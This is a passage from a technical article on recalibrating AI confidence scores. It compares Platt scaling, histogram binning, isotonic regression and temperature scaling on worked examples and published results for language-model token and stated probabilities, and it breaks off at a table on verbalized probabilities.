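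The fit again minimises log loss. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum. They also found that Platt's published code produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one of their two data sets, while their own version produced none.

For the ten answers, the slope is 1.12 and the intercept is −1.39. The five confidence levels become 0.28, 0.39, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.87. Their average over the ten answers is exactly 0.60, because fitting an intercept also requires the unweighted errors to sum to zero.

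These parameters describe the overconfidence differently from the calibration temperature. A T of 2.3 is equivalent to a slope of 0.43, so temperature scaling reduces the spread of the log-odds by more than half. Platt scaling barely changes the spread but lowers every score, because its intercept of −1.39 divides the odds of being right by four (exp(−1.39) ≈ 0.25). The standard error of the slope is about 0.9, which is too large to determine which description is correct.

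Kull and colleagues also show when the sigmoid is exactly the right curve. This is the case if the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same variance. The slope is then

a = (mean score of right answers − mean score of wrong answers) / variance.

In the example, the mean log-odds are 2.01 for right answers and 1.21 for wrong ones, and the variance within the groups is about 0.82. The formula gives a slope of 0.98, not far from the fitted 1.12. The sigmoid can also fit other distributions, provided the ratio between the densities for right and wrong answers changes with the score in the same way.

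Even a two-parameter sigmoid can overfit. If every right answer in the calibration set scores higher than every wrong one, the log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, and the sigmoid turns into a jump from 0 to 1. Khan and Misri came close to this in a group of questions where nearly all the confidences were close to 1 and an ordinary fitting routine produced slopes as large as 79,820. They prevented such steep slopes by limiting the size of each fitting step.

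Platt had a different safeguard, which was to replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets:

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for right answers and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for wrong ones,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With six right and four wrong, the targets are 0.875 and 0.167. The slope then drops to 0.74 and the intercept rises to −0.84, so a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.79 instead of 0.87. With thousands of cases the targets would be so close to 1 and 0 that the change would hardly matter.

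Stated confidences of 100% are also a problem for both formulas, because their log-odds are infinite. One has to replace 100% with a slightly lower value, and the choice affects the result. At a T of 2.3, replacing it with 0.99 gives a corrected confidence of 0.88, while replacing it with 0.9999 gives 0.98. Fitting and applying the map therefore require the same replacement.

### Histogram binning

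The other two methods do not assume a curve. Histogram binning comes from *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001), which compared ten methods on data from a 1998 data-mining contest. Binning greatly improved the probabilities from naive Bayes, a classifier that treats pieces of evidence as independent and so often counts the same evidence more than once.

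One first divides the scale into bins, usually of equal width or with equal numbers of cases. The corrected confidence for every score in a bin is then

q(b) = right answers in bin b / all answers in bin b.

The method has one free parameter per bin. It needs no optimiser, because the observed accuracy in each bin is the value that minimises squared error. It assumes that accuracy is roughly constant within each bin and that each bin holds enough cases to measure it.

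Splitting the ten answers at a confidence of 0.85 gives a lower bin with two right answers out of five and an upper bin with four out of five, so the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.80. Original scores of 0.60 and 0.80 now both become 0.40, but raising the original score from 0.84 to 0.86 doubles the corrected score.

Narrower bins remove these steps but fit noise. With ten bins of equal width, each of the five confidence levels falls into its own bin, and the corrected values are 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00. An answer at 0.70 would be corrected to 0 because of one failure, while an answer at 0.60 would be corrected to 0.50. The five empty bins would have no corrected value. In their code, Khan and Misri give an empty bin the overall accuracy and set the number of bins so that each has at least ten cases on average.

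### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data set the bin boundaries, under the single condition that corrected confidence must never fall as raw confidence rises. Statisticians had long used it for other problems before Zadrozny and Elkan applied it to classifier scores in 2002. Among all non-decreasing maps, it finds the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration set:

minimise Σ (outcome_i − q_i)², subject to q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q_n,

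with the cases in order of raw confidence. The number of free parameters isn't fixed in advance. It can be as high as the number of distinct scores, but is usually lower because many neighbouring scores end up with the same value.

The standard way to compute the fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955. It works as follows on the ten answers.

1. Sort the cases by confidence and put equal scores in one group. Give each group its observed accuracy. The values are 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00, from groups of 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 answers.
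2. Look for two neighbouring groups in which the lower score has the higher accuracy. Here 0.60 has an accuracy of 0.50, and 0.70 has an accuracy of 0.
3. Merge those groups and give the new group its combined accuracy. One of its three answers is right, so the value is 0.33.
4. Compare the merged group with its neighbours, and repeat until no value is higher than the next one.

The values are now 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00, which are in order, so the algorithm stops after one merge. The corrected confidences for the five levels are 0.33, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00.

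One merge can lead to another. If both answers at 0.80 had been wrong, that group would have an accuracy of 0. The merged group's accuracy of 0.33 would then be too high, so the two groups would merge, giving one right answer out of five, or 0.20, for all three levels. Since every merge reduces the number of groups by one, the algorithm always finishes.

The grouping of equal scores in step 1 is easy to overlook, but without it the same raw confidence can get two corrected values. If the ten rows started out separate, beginning with 0.60 wrong, 0.60 right and 0.70 wrong, the first row would keep the value 0 and the second would merge with the third at 0.50.

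Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules* that merging never rules out a better solution. For the groups at 0.60 and 0.70, the loss is smallest when each group's value equals its accuracy, which is 0.50 for the lower group and 0 for the upper. Those values are not permitted, because the lower group may not have the higher value. If the upper group has the higher value, lowering it to match the other group's brings it closer to 0 and reduces the loss. The best permitted values are therefore equal, and the best shared value is the two groups' combined accuracy.

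This argument holds whenever the expected loss never decreases as a value moves away from the observed frequency. All the usual proper scores have this property, so the same fit minimises squared error, log loss and the loss from wrong decisions at any fixed threshold. If one user of the shell agent reviews commands above a 1% probability of harm and another reviews those above 5%, the same isotonic map is the best non-decreasing map for both on the cases used for fitting.

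The fit also has a closed form. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of all answers from confidence level i to level j. The corrected value at level t is

q(t) = max over i ≤ t of [ min over j ≥ t of A(i, j) ].

For the 0.70 level, the lowest accuracy is 1/3 among ranges that start at 0.60 and 0 among ranges that start at 0.70. The higher of these, 1/3, matches the algorithm's result.

The algorithm only assigns values to scores that occur in the calibration set. A new score of 0.85 falls between 0.80, which is corrected to 0.50, and 0.90, which is corrected to 0.67. Khan and Misri's code gives it 0.67, the value for 0.90, while the widely used library scikit-learn draws a straight line between the two points and gives 0.58.

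### What each map gets wrong

The table shows all four fits, with scores computed on the same ten answers.

| Raw confidence | Right answers | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 of 2 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
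| Average: 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log loss: 0.71 | | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: 0.75 | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Temperature scaling leaves the low scores much too high. Platt scaling corrects the average, but it changes a confidence of 0.60 to 0.28, and that value depends as much on the assumed curve as on the two answers at 0.60, one of which was right. Using two bins removes all differences in confidence among the lower five answers and among the upper five.

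Isotonic regression is certain to have the lowest log loss here, because it picks the best non-decreasing map for these particular answers and the other three maps are also non-decreasing. Brümmer and du Preez therefore value it mainly as a benchmark. In their work on speaker recognition, they correct scores with a smooth formula, then compare its loss with that of the isotonic fit to see how much further a non-decreasing map could lower it.

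Isotonic regression's worst error is correcting a confidence of 0.95 to 1.00 on the basis of two correct answers. If the true accuracy at that level were 0.70, both answers would still be right 49% of the time. A single wrong answer at a corrected confidence of 1.00 makes the log loss infinite. Isotonic regression can also produce a probability of zero. If the 40 commands with the lowest risk scores in the shell agent's logs all proved harmless, it would give the next command with a score that low a zero probability of deleting anything important, and any threshold rule would let the command run.

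In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 cases, isotonic regression gave every case a corrected confidence of exactly 0 or 1. They recommend keeping its output between 0.02 and 0.98. This prevents infinite losses, but someone using these limits couldn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

The same study shows how much each map gains from fitting noise. Khan and Misri fitted a separate map for each of four groups of questions and measured the average ECE across the groups, first on the cases used for fitting and then on held-out cases.

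| Map | ECE on the fitted cases | ECE on cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 |

The zeros are expected, because both maps copy the accuracies observed in the fitted cases. The right-hand column is more useful, but it comes from one random division of the data. Over ten divisions, Platt scaling had the lowest average, 0.046, and the other three maps averaged between 0.074 and 0.078.

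Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, viewed isotonic regression more favourably. They compared it with fixed bins on Covertype, a large forest data set. As the fixed bins became narrower, they began to fit noise, while isotonic regression stopped adding groups at about the point where the loss on new data was lowest. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference from Khan and Misri's result. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, had already found that isotonic regression can correct any increasing distortion but does worse than Platt scaling when there is little data.

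A more flexible correction can make calibration worse, even when it is fitted to thousands of cases. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images to recalibrate a network that sorted pictures into 100 classes. Its ECE was 16.5% before correction, 1.3% after temperature scaling, 2.7% after histogram binning and 5.0% after isotonic regression. A version of Platt scaling with a full matrix of slopes, about 10,000 parameters, raised the ECE to 25.5%. The binning methods needed a separate map for each class, so they could also change the predicted class and lower the accuracy. Judging whether a given answer is right takes only one map, so these problems are smaller for a single confidence score.

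### What happens to the ranking

In the table, the AUROC stays at 0.75 for two of the maps and changes for the other two. The two that leave it unchanged are strictly increasing. A map g is strictly increasing if g(s) < g(t) whenever s < t, so it preserves the order of the scores, including ties. The AUROC depends only on whether the right answer scores higher than, lower than, or the same as the wrong answer in each pair of one right and one wrong answer, and g doesn't change this for any pair.

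Shen extends the proof to thresholds. Accepting answers with a raw score of at least t selects the same answers as accepting those with a corrected score of at least g(t). The correction therefore does not change which combinations of answers accepted and errors made are possible. Recalibration of this kind lets a user predict the error rate at a threshold but does not improve the choice of answers.

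Temperature scaling of a single score is strictly increasing for every T, but Platt scaling is so only if its slope is positive, which the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee. When the wrong answers in the calibration set have higher log-odds on average than the right ones, the fitted slope is negative. Platt scaling then reverses the ranking, so an answer at 0.95 gets a lower corrected confidence than one at 0.60, and an AUROC of 0.55 on new data becomes 0.45.

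A reversal could be correct if a model really is less accurate when it is more confident, but with a weak signal and a small calibration set, chance is the more likely cause. Kull and colleagues require the slope to be at least zero. If the fitted slope would otherwise be negative, it becomes exactly zero, and every answer gets the overall accuracy as its confidence. In Shen's study of small language models, all 22 fitted slopes were positive, even though the AUROC on the test questions was as low as 0.468. Checking the sign requires knowing the software's formula, because Platt originally wrote the sigmoid as 1/(1 + exp(A × s + B)), in which a negative A is normal.

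The proof does not cover temperature scaling of a full logit vector. This method preserves the ranking of options within a question but not always the ranking of confidences between questions, although Hao and colleagues write that their calibration methods, including this one, leave the ranking of confidences unchanged. Suppose the chosen answer to one question has a probability of 0.60 and three other options share the rest equally, while the chosen answer to another question has 0.55 and the only other option has 0.45. With a T of 2, the first falls to 0.41 and the second to 0.53, so their order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower the AUROC over a set of questions.

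Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. In the example, this raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.77, because the right answer at 0.60 had ranked below the wrong one at 0.70 and now ties with it, which counts as half a success. Berta and colleagues prove that these ties can never lower the AUROC on the fitting data, because the algorithm merges only groups that were equal or in the wrong order there. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, had already shown that the algorithm is equivalent to a known method for smoothing out dents in the ROC curve. On new data, the merged scores may have been in the right order, and the tie then loses information. Fixed bins lack even the guarantee on the fitting data, and in the example they lowered the AUROC to 0.71.

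Ties also reduce the number of thresholds a user can choose from. With the raw scores, a user could accept the best 2, 5, 7, 8 or all 10 answers. After isotonic regression the choices are 2, 5, 7 or 10, and after binning only 5 or 10. The loss is greater in practice. Shen's models stated an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values per setting. Platt scaling kept all of them, but isotonic regression reduced them to an average of 5.3, and to one in the worst cases.

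A user who can review only 30 of an agent's commands may therefore find that 200 of them share the highest corrected risk. The raw scores can still break that tie, so it makes sense to log both scores.

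## Correcting token probabilities

Temperature scaling suits token probabilities because dividing the logits changes every option at once. For any two options i and j,

q(i) / q(j) = (p(i) / p(j))^(1/T).

With a calibration temperature of 2, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The chosen answer stays the same, and the probabilities of the rejected options are corrected too. A map that acts on a single score would lower the 0.90 but would not determine how to divide the rest among the other options.

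Temperature scaling reverses a plausible cause of overconfidence. If a network has kept lowering its training loss by multiplying all its logits by a number above 1, dividing them by the same number restores the original logits.

### One temperature for a whole model

Guo and colleagues tried six maps on 19 combinations of network and data set. Temperature scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 10 of the 15 image tests. It was never the best in the four text tests, but it was always within one percentage point of the best map. They also tried a version with a separate factor for each class, and the fitted factors were nearly equal. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

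Those networks chose from a fixed list of classes. Kadavath and colleagues tried the method on language models trained on human preferences, whose token probabilities were badly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration curves on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76.

The damage did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, so the result may not hold for current models.

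### Raw scores on mathematical questions

Ma and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard, which has larger numbers, and 300 from SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a number.

The table shows the ECE before any correction. "Sequence" scores cover the whole response, and "answer" scores cover only the final number. The joint score is length-normalized. The table omits the joint score for the answer tokens because it never differs from the mean by more than 0.007.

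| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Sequence mean | Sequence joint | Answer mean | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
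| | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
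| | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.188 |
| | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.061 |

DeepSeek's measured accuracy is probably too low, because the model had learned to mark its final answers in a format the scoring program didn't look for.

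The dropout score measures how stable the answer is. Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, switched off random parts of the network and recomputed the probabilities of the answer tokens. They repeated this several times and gave a lower score the more the resulting distributions disagreed. The score had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. However, they had chosen the dropout rate for each model and data set by trying three rates on 100 labelled questions, so the score already depended on outcome data. The rate had a large effect for Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K tuning questions, where raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.510.

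### Why answer tokens saturate

If a model gave every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE would be one minus its accuracy. For both Qwen models, the ECE of the answer mean is within 0.001 of that value on all three data sets. Their answer tokens therefore have probabilities close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

The reason is that the model settles on an answer while it reasons. Its probability of giving answer a to question x is a sum over all the lines of reasoning r it might write:

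p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | r, x)

The probability of the answer token is only the last factor in the probability of the whole response, and it depends on the reasoning the model happened to write first. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of setting up a problem in a way that leads to 46 and a 40% chance of using a setup that leads to 48. Once it has written either setup, the matching number may have a probability of 0.99, because the uncertainty was in the words that set up the problem.

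*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had planned a preregistered analysis of the ECE of token probabilities, but reasoning that ended with a phrase such as "the answer should be: C" strongly biased the probability of the final letter. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports token-based confidence above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, with an ECE that grew at later steps of the reasoning.

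An answer token's probability is more informative when the model chooses its answer at that token. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without a separate reasoning phase on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The temperature-scaled probabilities of the option letters had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80.

P(True) can also saturate. For Qwen3-4B, its ECE is also close to one minus the accuracy on all three data sets. The model gives its verdict after reading its own finished argument. A shell agent that has just written "this folder holds only build files" might likewise give a very low probability of harm, even if it never looked inside the folder.

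### What the whole response adds

The sequence mean had a lower ECE than the answer mean in all 15 cases. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong responses overlapped at first, because many responses open with similar phrases. They then separated, rising for right answers and falling for wrong ones. Many small differences added up to this gap, so no single token had to be very improbable.

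A sequence score can have a low ECE partly by luck. If Llama-3.2-3B was overconfident at every level of the sequence mean, its average score was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on SVAMP and 0.89 on GSMHard. Its accuracy on those sets was 0.78, 0.82 and 0.26. The score looks well calibrated on the easier sets, GSM8K and SVAMP, because accuracy there happens to be close to the usual probability of a token.

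The joint score beat the mean on GSMHard for every model. Ma and colleagues suggest that it responds more strongly to an occasional improbable step. But the joint score is a geometric mean, which cannot exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so it would reduce overconfidence even if it were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It sometimes did worse than the mean where the models were more accurate, as with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

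The Brier scores allow a fairer comparison. Subtracting the squared ECE from a Brier score removes much of the penalty for miscalibration and gives a rough estimate of the score a good recalibration map could reach. The table shows the results for GSMHard, next to the score from giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Same confidence for all | Answer mean | Sequence joint |
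|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.192 |

For the Qwen models, the probabilities of the answer tokens are hardly more informative than a constant. The probabilities of the whole response are more informative in four of the five models, though with 400 questions the smaller differences could be noise.

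### What the corrections achieved

Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to every score. Their "Platt scaling" column contains temperature scaling for the answer tokens, and only P(True) received a slope and an intercept. They fitted the maps on 7,473 questions for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP, though 50 questions were often enough for a large improvement. The table shows the ECE on the test questions.

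| Model | Questions | Answer mean, isotonic | Answer mean, temperature (T) | P(True), isotonic | P(True), Platt (slope, intercept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.080 (1.82) | 0.058 | 0.059 (0.53, 0.48) |
| | GSMHard | 0.064 | 0.091 (2.37) | 0.057 | 0.087 (0.57, −1.74) |
| | SVAMP | 0.020 | 0.084 (1.91) | 0.045 | 0.039 (0.54, 0.43) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.074 | 0.104 (1.74) | 0.076 | 0.044 (0.65, 1.07) |
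| | GSMHard | 0.027 | 0.105 (2.27) | 0.031 | 0.047 (0.79, −1.36) |
| | SVAMP | 0.036 | 0.044 (1.79) | 0.055 | 0.029 (0.61, 0.80) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.012 | 0.071 (1.68) | 0.017 | 0.016 (0.054, 0.46) |
| | GSMHard | 0.068 | 0.100 (2.15) | 0.066 | 0.065 (0.065, −1.29) |
| | SVAMP | 0.016 | 0.061 (1.67) | 0.034 | 0.013 (0.022, 0.83) |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.015 | 0.030 (3.19) | 0.015 | 0.016 (0.39, 1.54) |
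| | GSMHard | 0.034 | 0.114 (3.62) | 0.049 | 0.078 (0.52, −1.38) |
| | SVAMP | 0.003 | 0.022 (3.22) | 0.007 | 0.004 (0.46, 1.22) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.019 | 0.044 (3.90) | 0.020 | 0.019 (0.18, 1.70) |
| | GSMHard | 0.077 | 0.131 (4.48) | 0.091 | 0.092 (0.11, −0.18) |
| | SVAMP | 0.035 | 0.043 (3.88) | 0.032 | 0.032 (−0.30, 6.02) |

On GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer mean from 0.622 to 0.064 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.110), and temperature scaling cut it to 0.091 (0.062 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, but isotonic regression had the lower ECE for the answer mean in all 15 cases, so its advantage for this measure is probably real.

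Ma and colleagues attribute this to its flexible curve. The P(True) results suggest that a second parameter may provide much of the benefit. Platt scaling, which has an intercept that shifts the whole scale, beat isotonic regression in eight cases, lost in six and tied in one.

On GSM8K, isotonic regression gave each Llama model almost the same ECE whichever token score it corrected, 0.054 to 0.058 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.074 to 0.076 for Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in the fit is unlikely to explain the remaining error, since there were 7,473 calibration questions. Those questions came from GSM8K's public training split, which may have been in the models' training data. If the models were more accurate on them than on the test set, every map would produce confidence that was too high on the test set. For P(True) with Llama-3.2-3B, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076.

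A score can have a low ECE after correction and still not be useful. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Qwen3-4B's answer mean on GSMHard from 0.298 to 0.077, but the Brier score afterwards was 0.217, worse than the 0.210 from giving every answer the model's accuracy as its confidence. The correction had moved values near 1 closer to the accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic regression on the sequence mean gave an ECE of 0.050 for the same model and questions, so the whole response looks like a better input than the answer alone.

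The fitted slopes for P(True) show the same problem. For DeepSeek on SVAMP, the slope was 0.022 and the intercept 0.83. If the input is the log-odds of P(True), the map turns −5 into 0.67 and 5 into 0.72. Its output therefore barely depends on the verdict, yet the map cut the ECE by 95%.

Qwen3-4B on SVAMP has the only negative slope, −0.30, with an intercept of 6.02. The correction therefore raises a P(True) of 0.5 to 0.998 but lowers one with log-odds of 10, which is almost 1, to 0.95. This reverses the ranking of answers by confidence, but the ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032 because most corrected values are close to the accuracy of 0.943. If the model was about as accurate on the 700 calibration questions, it got only about 40 wrong, so the negative slope may be due to chance.

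### When one temperature is enough

A reliability diagram with log-odds on both axes helps in choosing a recalibration method. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, temperature scaling of a single score is enough. If the line is straight but misses the origin, Platt scaling is needed because it adds an intercept. If the points curve by more than noise can explain, isotonic regression may be worth its extra flexibility.

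The temperatures that Ma and colleagues fitted depended mostly on the model, ranging from 1.67 to 2.37 for the Llama and DeepSeek models and from 3.19 to 4.48 for the Qwen models. Every model also needed a higher temperature on GSMHard than on the other two data sets, so a value fitted on easy questions would leave the model overconfident on hard ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its data set.

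A single temperature works poorly when different kinds of questions need opposite corrections. Laya, the small model that Khan and Misri studied, was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Because these errors partly cancelled, the ECE over all questions was only 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised that ECE to 0.173. With a separate temperature for each group, the average ECE across groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073.

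*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) also fitted a temperature for each question type. This raised the benchmark scores of two overconfident models, Gemma 4 12B by 10.0 points and Gemma 4 31B by 6.7 points. In a separate test, a single temperature left the ECE of one fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B unchanged at 0.092. The recipe replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that the correction could never make a model more confident. That rule would have blocked the correction in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), where the best temperature was 0.469.

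In that Laya study, separate temperatures for each question type barely improved on a single temperature. Isotonic regression had the lowest log loss on the fitting data, 0.446, but scored 0.774 on held-out data, worse than no correction. It had assigned probabilities near zero to some correct options. Temperatures fitted by the number of options had a held-out log loss of 0.535.

Another difficulty is that most tokens in generated text have little to do with whether the answer is right. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature to all the response tokens in a general set of instructions and answers. This reduced Llama-2-7b-Chat's ECE on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then added a small network layer that chose a temperature for each token from the model's internal state,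 and the ECE fell to 0.125. Because this layer uses more than the confidence score, it can adjust two equal probabilities differently.

In code, a single token can decide whether a change works. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on bug fixes, security fixes and changes requested by reviewers. The lowest token probability in the revision was a better input for Platt scaling than an average over all tokens. They also improved calibration by grouping similar examples and fitting a separate map to each group. In earlier work on program repair, one Platt map for all examples had given nearly every repair the same confidence.

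A recalibration map can produce scores that are perfectly calibrated overall but too high for some groups of prompts and too low for others. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so that the errors cancel overall. Their method repeatedly finds the combination of prompt group and confidence level with the largest error, and shifts those scores towards the observed accuracy. The groups may overlap.

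### Histogram binning

There are few results for plain histogram binning on the token probabilities of generative models. Ma and colleagues did not test it, and Lin and colleagues left out both it and isotonic regression because they expected them to overfit on data sets of the usual size.

The closest result comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested scaling-binning, which fits a smooth curve before sorting the scores into bins. It barely changed Llama-2-7b-Chat's ECE on MMLU, from 0.298 to 0.296, and raised Qwen-7b-Chat's ECE on trivia questions from 0.272 to 0.320. They fitted it to tokens from general instruction data, so these figures don't show how binning would perform when fitted to right and wrong answers from the same task.

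Evidence on binning from classifiers is mixed. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 15 of 19 cases. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, and found that smooth maps did better than binning. Neither study used a generative language model.

If token probabilities are saturated, with nearly all the answer tokens above 0.9, ten bins of equal width put nearly all the answers in the top bin and give them the same corrected confidence. Bins with equal numbers of answers could still separate 0.999 from 0.99999 if the logs record enough decimal places.

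## Correcting stated numbers

A stated confidence comes without logits. The model writes "90", and the recalibration map has only the number 0.90 to work with. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling act on log-odds, so one has to convert the number first:

log-odds(0.90) = log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression don't need this step because they give the same result on either scale, provided the bin boundaries are converted along with the numbers.

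Stated values of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds, so they need replacements. The choice matters a lot because many models often state 100. A stated 95 has log-odds of 2.94. Replacing 100 with 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.60, not far above that, but replacing it with 0.999999 gives 13.8, and the answers at 100 then largely determine the slope of a Platt fit. On a scale of whole percentages, 100 covers everything above 99.5, so 0.995 is a reasonable replacement for 100, and 0.005 for 0.

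### The double-softmax error

Code for temperature scaling usually expects logits and ends with a softmax. Someone who passes it stated probabilities applies the softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, call this "re-softmaxing" and show what it does. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.99 probability of being positive and 0.01 of being negative. At a temperature of 1, the code computes

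exp(0.99) / (exp(0.99) + exp(0.01)) = 2.69 / 3.70 = 0.73,

and the other option gets 0.27. A nearly certain judgment has become a weak preference, although a temperature of 1 should change nothing. If a shell agent stated a 1% probability of harm and a 99% probability of no harm, the same mistake would raise the risk to 27%.

The damage grows with the number of options. Stated probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e, or about 2.72. With K options, every output q therefore satisfies

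1 / (K − 1 + e) ≤ q ≤ e / (K − 1 + e).

For two options, the resulting probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. For 60 options, it is at most 0.044, even when the stated certainty is 1.00.

The remedy is to undo the softmax before scaling. The original logits are out of reach, because many sets of logits give the same probabilities, but any one of those sets will do. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of each stated probability and add the same constant to all of them, which has no effect on the softmax. The corrected probabilities are then

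q = softmax(log(p) / T),

which is the same as raising each stated probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing. The renormalization also repairs stated probabilities that don't add up to 1. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave probabilities with a sum of 1 more than 95% of the time on the two smaller sets of labels, but Mixtral 8x7B managed this for only 58% to 75% of the texts, depending on the data set.

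Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on these three models, which are now old. The models classified film reviews (two labels), short texts that express an emotion (six labels) and commands to a voice assistant (60 labels), stating a probability for every label. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after scaling, with the sampling temperature at zero.

| Texts | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
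|---|---|---|---|
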